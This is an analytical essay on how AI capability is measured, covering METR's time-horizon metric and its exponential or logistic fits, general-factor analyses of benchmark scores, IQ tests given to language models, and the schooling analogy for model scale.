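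Some of the mismatch may also come from the way METR fits its curve. Lewis, who doubts that any capability score has equal steps, points out that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops through 50% sooner. A measure is somewhat fragile if better results can lower the score, and the 80% horizon depends even more on the slope. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would need many more very short tasks. For Opus 4.5, it would be about four minutes assuming a constant failure rate, but seven seconds on METR's curve.

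### Whether the exponential describes people

Lewis proposes instead that the exponential comes from the people METR timed. He suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially with the task's difficulty relative to their ability. A mathematics doctoral student might answer an exam question in an hour, while an educated outsider would first need to study textbooks for weeks.

Tasks at five evenly spaced levels of difficulty might take people 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. A model that advanced one level a year would be improving at a constant rate, but its time horizon would quadruple every year. If Lewis is right, METR's chart shows the same kind of progress.

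Some evidence about people supports him. When many people do the same task, their times tend to differ by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and psychologists often model completion times this way. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks that came from maintaining METR's software. The engineers already knew the code, so few people would conclude that they were ten times as good at programming.

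Lewis also plots the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. The share rises in a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterwards. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points. This part of his case is weaker because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude from seconds to hours, so each doubling adds a similar number of solved tasks almost automatically. If the tasks were spread evenly by hours instead of orders of magnitude, the same models would have produced a different line.

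The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same relationship to time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The straight line on the index chart and the exponential curve on the time-horizon chart are therefore two ways of drawing much the same results, rather than rival accounts of AI progress.

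Lewis considers what would follow if the horizon were a literal measure of capability. METR's revised estimates are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a rise of 426 minutes. Because the rise exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, one product update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Similarly, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

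The example is partly luck, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon its advance is only about 40 per cent as large as all the earlier progress combined. But another example would raise much the same problem, because in any exponential series the latest doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones together. We accept this for the world's stock of AI chips, where it is true, but it seems absurd for capability, which suggests that people do not think of capability as proportional to task length.

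A defender of exponential progress can avoid the absurd conclusion by counting doublings instead of minutes, but this gives up the claim that capability grows exponentially. The horizon doubled 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and more than six times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which sounds about right. Counting doublings means using the logarithm of the horizon, and on that scale progress is a straight line, with perhaps a bend in 2024.

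Successive doublings in task length may not represent equal improvements in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

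### Time as the price of labour

The best answer to Lewis is that employers pay for time. If a model can take over tasks worth two hours of wages instead of one, we can reasonably say that its usefulness on each task has doubled, whether or not its intelligence has. Exponential growth in the horizon would then mean exponential growth in the model's usefulness per task.

Lewis finds that this reply helps only a little, partly because a horizon does not measure an amount of labour. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a company could already get a thousand hours of that work from a model with a one-hour horizon. Longer horizons help with work that cannot be split up, such as debugging a program in which each fix exposes another bug.

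Failures and checking also reduce the value of a model's work. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks, and a person does the task from scratch whenever it fails. If checking the model's work takes one hour, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours per task and saves three. If checking takes five hours, the average is nine hours, one more than the person would spend without the model.

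METR's studies of software developers show that AI's effect on their speed can improve much less than its task horizon grows. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* includes a study in which experienced developers were 19 per cent slower when they used AI. Lewis notes that later work by METR pointed to a gain of about 20 per cent, with many caveats. Going from 19 per cent slower to 20 per cent faster is an improvement of less than 1.5 times, while the horizon grew about fivefold over the same period, from roughly one hour to five.

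The comparison may be unfair to AI, because developers could have used some of the early gains to make their work more pleasant instead of faster. Lewis also grants that AI has transformed programming, and some engineers have told him they no longer write code by hand. But the horizon was rising on trend throughout that change, so nobody could have worked out its timing from METR's chart.

Records of AI's work inside companies give a more direct test and help show whether the gap between test tasks and real work is growing. Naam found benchmark estimates to be 33 and 41 times too long. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and at about nine minutes at Google. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

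OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the success rates of its agents over a slightly longer period.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can estimate the horizon's growth from these four success rates in two ways. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the horizon is inversely proportional to the negative logarithm of the success rate. On the shorter tasks it therefore grew by a factor of ln 0.23 / ln 0.46, or 1.9, and the longer tasks give the same factor, so it doubled in about seven and a half months. If we instead draw a logistic curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months.

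Real research tasks also show rapid growth. Doubling every four months would have increased the horizon 3.4-fold over the same period, compared with 1.9 or 2.6 times here, so these figures support Naam's claim that the gap is widening, though not by much. They could also understate progress if researchers gave their agents harder work as the agents improved. The averages hide large differences between tasks, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of those that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

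METR has also tried a measure based on money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each one per cent gain in speed. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run.

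GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The highest estimated horizon was $3,300, enough to pay a person for 22 hours at METR's assumed rate. One contest is weak evidence about AI research in general, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. But the method addresses an economic question without converting it into task length, and it counts partial progress.

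### Whether the growth is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's horizon data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well as an exponential one. They took the 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizons by minimising the squared errors in minutes. On their curve, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed after that.

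The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but this gap overstates the logistic curve's advantage. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 per cent error counts equally for every model. Squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a horizon of 160 minutes by a tenth adds 256 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4 instead of 4 adds only 16. The logistic curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

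They do not state the ceiling of their curve, but it must be twice the curve's height in June 2025, when growth was fastest. METR's estimates were about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the ceiling must be around three to four and a half hours. The reported error also sets an upper limit. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the curve cannot be more than about 20 minutes off for any of them. It was therefore below 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower still in June, so its ceiling is below 5 hours 15 minutes.

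Later models have gone well past that, so the fitted curve has failed as a forecast. METR published its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, two months before the date on the preprint. The estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came in the spring. Even the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is above any ceiling the curve allows.

METR had given a reason to expect this, which is that small changes in the data can greatly change a logistic curve's estimated ceiling when growth has not clearly slowed. Growth could still slow, and another logistic curve with a later turning point would fit today's data. Ge and colleagues said that they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Even so, they changed their title to the more confident *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*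 for the machine-learning conference ICML.

They also offer a model in which a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each factor follows its own S-shaped curve. They prove that if several such curves level off one after another, their product can keep growing exponentially until near the end. An exponential trend would then come from a series of breakthroughs and last only as long as researchers kept making new ones. According to their fit, growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024, and growth in the boost from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026.

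Researchers can get some evidence about a model's basic ability by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under this condition at probably 15 to 40 minutes. A forecast based on models up to April 2026 had predicted that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If basic ability were levelling off, we would not expect a model to be years ahead of that forecast. The estimate is rough, though, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the set. Training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives without reasoning.

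### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Others see progress speeding up rather than levelling off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible trends, from a straight line to a hyperbolic curve. The researchers fitted each one to the early data, tested its predictions for models from the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Unlike Ge and colleagues, they tested every curve on results it had not been fitted to.

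The Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best description of this acceleration was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

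Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so its result means that the horizon itself switched in 2024 from one exponential to a faster one. The data do not show that the growth rate is rising continuously, although several curves with a continuously rising rate also fitted well.

The three measures that agree are less independent than they appear because all of them consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up. WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, is closer to a test that developers had not trained models for, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

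Lewis suspects that a change of tests produced the bend. METR's shortest tasks and its HCAST tasks are in effect two benchmarks, and the leading models moved from the first to the second at about the time their progress seemed to speed up. An HCAST task is like a chain of short tasks that must all succeed, so a small gain in reliability sharply raises a model's chance of completing it. Models improving at a steady rate would therefore appear to speed up when they reached the HCAST tasks.

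The Epoch Capabilities Index could bend for a similar reason. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards, many of them tests of reasoning, have fitted slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no join between older and newer tests, shows no bend. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Reasoning models and reasoning tests arrived together, so the bend would appear in the same year under either explanation.

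Fithian's analysis helps to separate them. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and the leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the growth in that period was unusually easy. But growth did not slow after that. From o1 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months, compared with about every seven months from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is five hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months. The acceleration looks real unless, roughly as Lewis suggests, each doubling above 30 minutes requires less improvement than each doubling below two minutes did.

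The later acceleration that METR found at Anthropic cannot come from the same join, because it began around October 2025, when the company's models were already well past the shortest tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimates that progress there is now 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. However, the company's internal tests might have joins of their own.

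The cleanest test of the 2024 bend would be to give models from before and after that year the same tasks, all of one kind and hard enough to challenge both groups. Researchers may soon be unable to run this test. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers no longer offered some older ones to the public.

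## Whether one score can describe a model as IQ describes a person

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index each describe an AI model with one number, much as an IQ score describes a person. Psychologists can justify a single score for people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If the same is true of models, the weight we give each ability in the score matters less.

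### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on very different ones, and he proposed that a general factor, which he called g, explained this. The correlation between two tests is a number between −1 and 1. At 0, a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and at 1 it predicts the other score exactly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

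We can calculate how well a single number sums up a set of tests. If there are k tests and every pair has a correlation of r, the best single summary accounts for this share of the variance, or spread, in people's scores:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

When 12 tests have a correlation of 0.47 with one another, a single summary score accounts for 51 per cent of the variance in results. The rest comes from narrower abilities and chance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual range for people. A single score looks better than it is when there are few tests. With five tests, it would account for 20 per cent of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated.

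The general factor is very consistent. Researchers have calculated it from different, independently designed sets of tests, and the results correlate at more than 0.95. It also predicts how well people do at school and at work, and how healthy they are.

None of this proves that a single mental power drives all of a person's scores. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without one. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 0.5, close to the figure for real tests. Krakauer therefore separates g as a statistical pattern, which is well established, from g as a cause, which psychologists still dispute.

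The factor also does not supply a unit of intelligence. If everyone's scores doubled, or rose by ten points, all the correlations would stay the same. The factor describes how people differ from one another, so it can show that one person is likely to beat another on most tests, but not that she is twice as intelligent.

### The general factor in models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next token. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at prediction, a trade-off that a single score would hide. The statistical fit was poor, which is unsurprising with so few models.

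Ilić and Gignac started with nearly 4,000 models from the website Hugging Face, removed those that looked like copies of one another, and kept 591. The average correlation between scores on the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. On this evidence, the general factor is stronger in models than in people.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. Nine of the 12 came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Three of them, covering ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge, had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they measured almost the same thing. Many of the 12 also had hundreds of questions, so chance affected their scores less than it affects scores on the short tests psychologists give to people. Among the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still slightly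 higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 that psychologists find between the verbal parts of a standard IQ test.

Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but that statistical model did not work. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) counts as a two-factor result. They chose the term "artificial general ability" over "intelligence" because a language model may do well by having learned the material rather than by reasoning about new problems.

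Later studies have mostly found one large factor too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looked for it in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks, and Krakauer used five that had complete results for 19 models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
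|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% by a general factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half by the largest factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the largest factor |

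The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because Krakauer's set of tests is so small. But every study found that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. This supports using a single score to decide which of two models is probably better, at least when their scores are far apart. When scores are close, a higher rank may not reflect a real difference, because leaderboard scores are very noisy, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Cartography*.

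### How size can create a general factor

A strong factor can appear even when the abilities behind it are unrelated. Suppose a researcher gives a mathematics test and a writing test to 12 models, four of each size. Each cell shows a model's mathematics score, then its writing score.

| Size | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
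| Medium | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| Large | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Among models of the same size, mathematics and writing scores are uncorrelated. Yet across all 12 models the correlation is 0.96, and a single factor accounts for 98 per cent of the variance, because larger models do better at both. If the average scores for the three sizes were 45, 50 and 55 instead of 20, 50 and 80, the correlation would be 0.4. The strength of the factor therefore depends on which models the researcher includes.

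Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size goes up with vocabulary because both increase with age. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people of about the same age, but studies of AI usually mix models of very different sizes and release dates.

Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data. The correlations between the benchmarks it tracks are weaker evidence of a general ability than they appear, because some benchmarks cover models from several years, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The median correlation, based on how the benchmarks rank the models, is 0.73. It is nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79).

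Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line to scores by release date, then analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. The largest factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. By the formula above, 77 per cent still corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71, well above the figure for people. However, companies often release large and small models in the same month, so removing the effect of date does not remove the effect of size.

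Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and model size, measured by the number of parameters. If size affects each test only through the general factor, controlling for size would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67, so most of the factor would come from something else. Training computation could explain more of the factor than size does, because it also depends on the amount of data.

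### Other reasons why scores rise together

Most language models share the same basic design and learn from overlapping collections of web text. This text covers mathematics, law, medicine and programming, so a model trained on more of it usually gets more practice in all four subjects. The general factor might weaken if developers started to specialise.

Krakauer thinks this is already happening. On a set of four benchmarks, the largest factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But he accepts that the later group, with four models, is too small to confirm the change. The largest factor also tends to account for less of the variance when models are closer in ability, as the table of model sizes showed.

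He also finds that when he removes the general factor from the five-benchmark data, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks become negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models have specialised abilities beneath the general one, but the calculation would produce negative correlations in almost any data. Every test counts about equally here, so removing the factor amounts to comparing each model's scores with its own average. No model can be above its own average on every test, and with five tests the remaining correlations must average about −0.25. Two correlations are more informative because they stayed strongly positive, one between competition mathematics and hard science questions and the other between school arithmetic and short programming tasks, though 19 models are too few to be sure of a pattern.

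Benchmark designers influence the results too. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected those that a model could answer. Such a test is useful for following progress, but its questions are not a fair sample of intellectual work. If designers mostly choose difficult academic problems with answers that are easy to check, their benchmarks may agree with one another because they all cover the same small part of what people do.

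### One ability or many separate efforts

In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

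The second-largest factor in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at doing tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the factor "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The factor was only borderline statistically significant.

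A better test would be an unusual task that developers had not trained their models for. If the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability, scores on that task should follow it. Scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of odd machine-learning problems, follow the factor about as closely as scores on conventional benchmarks do. However, WeirdML still tests programming, which developers care about a great deal, and outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

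The answer matters for the claim that capability compounds. In the deep world, a growth rate for general capability would describe a real property of models, although we would still need a proper scale to measure it. In the contingent world, it would average the results of many separate efforts and could change whenever companies moved money between them. Epoch AI notes that progress could remain broad even then, as long as developers could pay for improvements in every area.

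Some researchers avoid the question by giving each model several scores. José Hernández-Orallo, one of Burnell's co-authors, has worked on a method that rates how much each test question demands of different abilities, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. Researchers can then find the level of each demand at which a model starts to fail. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, these levels can suggest whether it lacked the knowledge or could not follow the reasoning. Unlike a factor, the rating scales stay the same when researchers add models to the sample, but someone has to decide which abilities to include.

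### IQ tests for AI

In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving ChatGPT the verbal parts of a human IQ test. It got the highest possible marks for general knowledge and for explaining what two things have in common.

The best-known series of results comes from Maxim Lott's website TrackingAI. It uses the online test of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs, which has 35 puzzles about patterns of shapes. In March 2024, when Lott first described the puzzles to models in words, GPT-4 solved an average of 13, equivalent to an IQ of 85, and Claude 3 became the first model to score above 100, according to Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024). Six months later, o1 solved 25 of the 35 puzzles.

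The Mensa questions are public and models may have seen them in training, so Lott wrote a second set and kept it offline. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 kept its lead on the new questions, which suggests that its improvement did not come only from memorizing questions. But the scores on the two tests are quite different.

| Model | Public Mensa test | Unpublished test |
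|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (tested March 2024) | 85 | – |
| o3 (April 2025) | 136 | 116 |
| Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 147 | – |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and GPT-5.4 Pro (April 2026) | 145 | – |

o3 scored 20 points higher on the public test than on the unpublished one, and Grok-4 scored 10 points higher. Harder unpublished questions may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough that the public scores deserve little trust. The figures for o3 are from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, and those for Grok-4 are from AIgazine.

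Press reports also disagree about the best score in 2025. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) gives 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, while Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gives 135 as the year's best. An IQ score is only a rank, so the rise from 135 to 145 cannot show the exponential growth in pattern recognition and logic that Pulse describes. About one person in 100 scores 135 or more and about one in 740 scores 145 or more, so the higher score is about seven times as rare but only 7 per cent larger. Neither figure measures how much better the newer models are at solving puzzles.

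### Whether the same score means the same thing

An IQ of 126 is useful information about a person because, in people, skill at these puzzles correlates with many other abilities. To interpret a model's 126 in the same way, we would need the test to have measurement invariance, which means that members of two groups who have equal ability get equal scores on average.

A simple formula for a test score is

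score = a + b × ability + chance

Here a is the starting level and b is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. Suppose that b is 5 for both people and models, but that a is 10 for people and 20 for models because the models have seen similar puzzles in training. If a person and a model both score 25, the person's ability is 3 and the model's is 1. We could still compare models with one another, since a is 20 for all of them. If b also differed between people and models, a five-point gain would not mean the same improvement in a model as in a person.

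*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that any valid comparison between people and models requires measurement invariance. The clearest evidence that it can fail comes from personality questionnaires, which often include opposite statements such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one usually disagree with the other, but language models tend to agree with both. *GYROval* (2026) reports correlations between the two kinds of statement of −0.69 to −0.82 in people and 0.61 to 0.81 in language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models in which the usual five personality factors did not appear, even though some of the standard checks on the test looked satisfactory.

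Ability tests can fail in a similar way, even though their puzzles have right answers and a model can't score well just by agreeing. Many IQ tests ask people to do sums or repeat a list of digits, because people who are good at these tend to be good at other mental tasks. A pocket calculator would get every sum right and a tape recorder would repeat any list, but neither could do anything else on the test. A language model is far more versatile than either, but we still can't assume that a model that scores high on one task will be good at others, as a person tends to be.

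*GYROval* also notes that researchers disagree about whether it is reasonable to require strict invariance, since questionnaires often fail it when psychologists compare people from different countries. A practical alternative is to check what a score predicts. If models with higher puzzle scores also did better at unrelated work, the score would be useful for comparing models. To compare a model with a person, we would also need to know that a model with an IQ of 126 does that work about as well as people with an IQ of 126. The uneven abilities of current models make this unlikely.

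### Uneven abilities

AI researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and it is clearest when people and models take the same tests. In August 2026, researchers who added groups of people to an index like Epoch AI's found that no single scale could rank all the groups and models correctly. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in the original ARC-AGI, but capable people without specialist training scored 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. Many models do well on GPQA Diamond and poorly on ARC-AGI.

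The researchers therefore gave every person and model four scores. The best models scored higher than every human group in scientific knowledge, about the same as capable non-specialists on long computer tasks, and lower than experts on abstract puzzles. The fourth score, for older question-answering tests, was uninformative because nobody had given those tests to recent models. The results are fragile because only 6 per cent of the possible test scores existed, and the researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything. But the raw scores also show that the models compare better with humans on the science questions than on the puzzles.

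A model's abilities can also depend heavily on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small environments, like video games, whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the information available to the model as it works.

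If we treat these figures as success rates, the change of software raised Astra's log-odds by 6.4. Six months of progress in models took the success rate from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent, which raised the log-odds by 5.8. In percentage points, better models added 62 and the change of software added 37. Whether better models or better software contributed more therefore depends on the scale.

The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, because that score comes from testing every model under the same conditions. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do for a customer might reasonably prefer the higher one. IQ testers rarely face this choice, because a person brings the same memory to every test, whereas developers can redesign a model's memory from one day to the next. A near-perfect score does not mean that Astra matches people at everything else, and the foundation says it is not claiming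 that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### Charts that put AI and people on one line

Despite these problems, many charts show AI rising past animals and people on a single scale of intelligence. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, an online post from the spring of 2025, argues that such charts make no sense. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, yet it could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages, a combination that no human upbringing could produce. According to the post, AI was as good as an expert at some tasks and useless at others, rather than ten times worse than people at everything.

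The examples soon became outdated. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, wrote exactly 269 words, and the author added a correction because Gemini had finished a Pokémon game it supposedly couldn't win. Another commenter pointed out that language models process tokens instead of words, so writing an exact number of words is harder for them than it looks. The author replied that the argument depended on how sharply a model's abilities vary, not on any particular failure. This is fair, because a model's abilities can remain uneven even after a particular weakness is fixed.

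The best defence of the charts is the claim that AI will overtake people at most tasks at roughly the same time. One commenter agreed that a single line describes today's models poorly, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On a chart that covers a century, a five-year spread would be barely wider than the line itself. This claim could be true even if intelligence isn't a single quantity and the scale doesn't have equal steps.

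The four scores from August 2026 allow an early check of this defence. Models have been above every human group in scientific knowledge since 2023, although that score measures how much they remember more than whether they can do science. The researchers' main forecast is that AI will overtake the best people at abstract puzzles by the middle of 2028. The spread between these two abilities would then be about five years, which is already at the limit of what the defence allows. In four of their ten runs, however, the calculation settled on a different solution that placed the best models below the average person at puzzles. On the other hand, the forecast came before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, so AI may overtake the best people at puzzles sooner. The scores also leave out physical work such as plumbing, and including it could make the spread much wider.

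## What human brains, schooling and animals can tell us about model scale

A chart that places AI above chimpanzees and below professors needs a reason for the distances between them, and that reason is usually an analogy. People compare a model to a child moving up through school, a parameter to a brain cell, or the gap between the next generation of AI and humans to the gap between humans and apes. Forecasts can depend heavily on these comparisons. One of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s based its main quantity, the computation needed to train a system that could transform the economy, on estimates of how much computation brains perform.

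### A child going through school

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler. He expects another jump of the same size by the end of 2027, which could bring models to PhD level. He bases each comparison on what impressed people at the time. GPT-2 wrote a fairly coherent story about unicorns, though the example was hand-picked. GPT-3 could correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic and use a made-up word in a new sentence. GPT-4 could write complicated programs and find its own mistakes in them. He calls the analogy "highly imperfect" but finds it informative.

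To predict the next jump from this comparison with pupils, we need to know how far apart its levels are. Suppose the three pupils are 4, 8 and 17 years old. Aschenbrenner uses estimates that GPT-3 took about 75 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took 27 to 133 times as much as GPT-3. He thinks better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100, nearly all of it after GPT-3.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
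|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1.9 orders of magnitude | 2.4–4.1 orders of magnitude |
| School years per order of magnitude, at ages 4, 8 and 17 | 2.1 | 2.2–3.7 |
| School years per order of magnitude, at ages 3, 10 and 17 | 3.7 | 1.7–2.9 |

Each order of magnitude brings more schooling than the last under the first set of ages and less under the second, though both sets fit the words "preschooler" and "elementary schooler" equally well. Even exact ages would not help much, because education researchers disagree about whether children learn more in a year at five or at fifteen.

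Models also gain abilities in a different order from children. GPT-2 could write a paragraph about the American Civil War but had trouble counting to five. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. We can infer a lot from a child's school grade because children's abilities develop together. A teacher can assume that a new tenth-grader will find the classroom and remember yesterday's lesson. We can't assume either of these things about a model that passes a tenth-grade exam, because models' abilities are so uneven.

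The ladder is more helpful as a rough guide to usefulness. GPT-3 could write simple marketing copy, while Aschenbrenner used GPT-4 every day to write code and revise drafts. Describing a model as "about as good as a bright teenager" may give someone a fair first impression of what to hand over to it, as long as the work resembles schoolwork. But the ladder only ranks the models, so it is no reason to expect the step from high-school student to expert to take as much computation as the step from preschooler to high-school student. In people, the later step takes years of practice at a job.

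### Neurons, synapses and parameters

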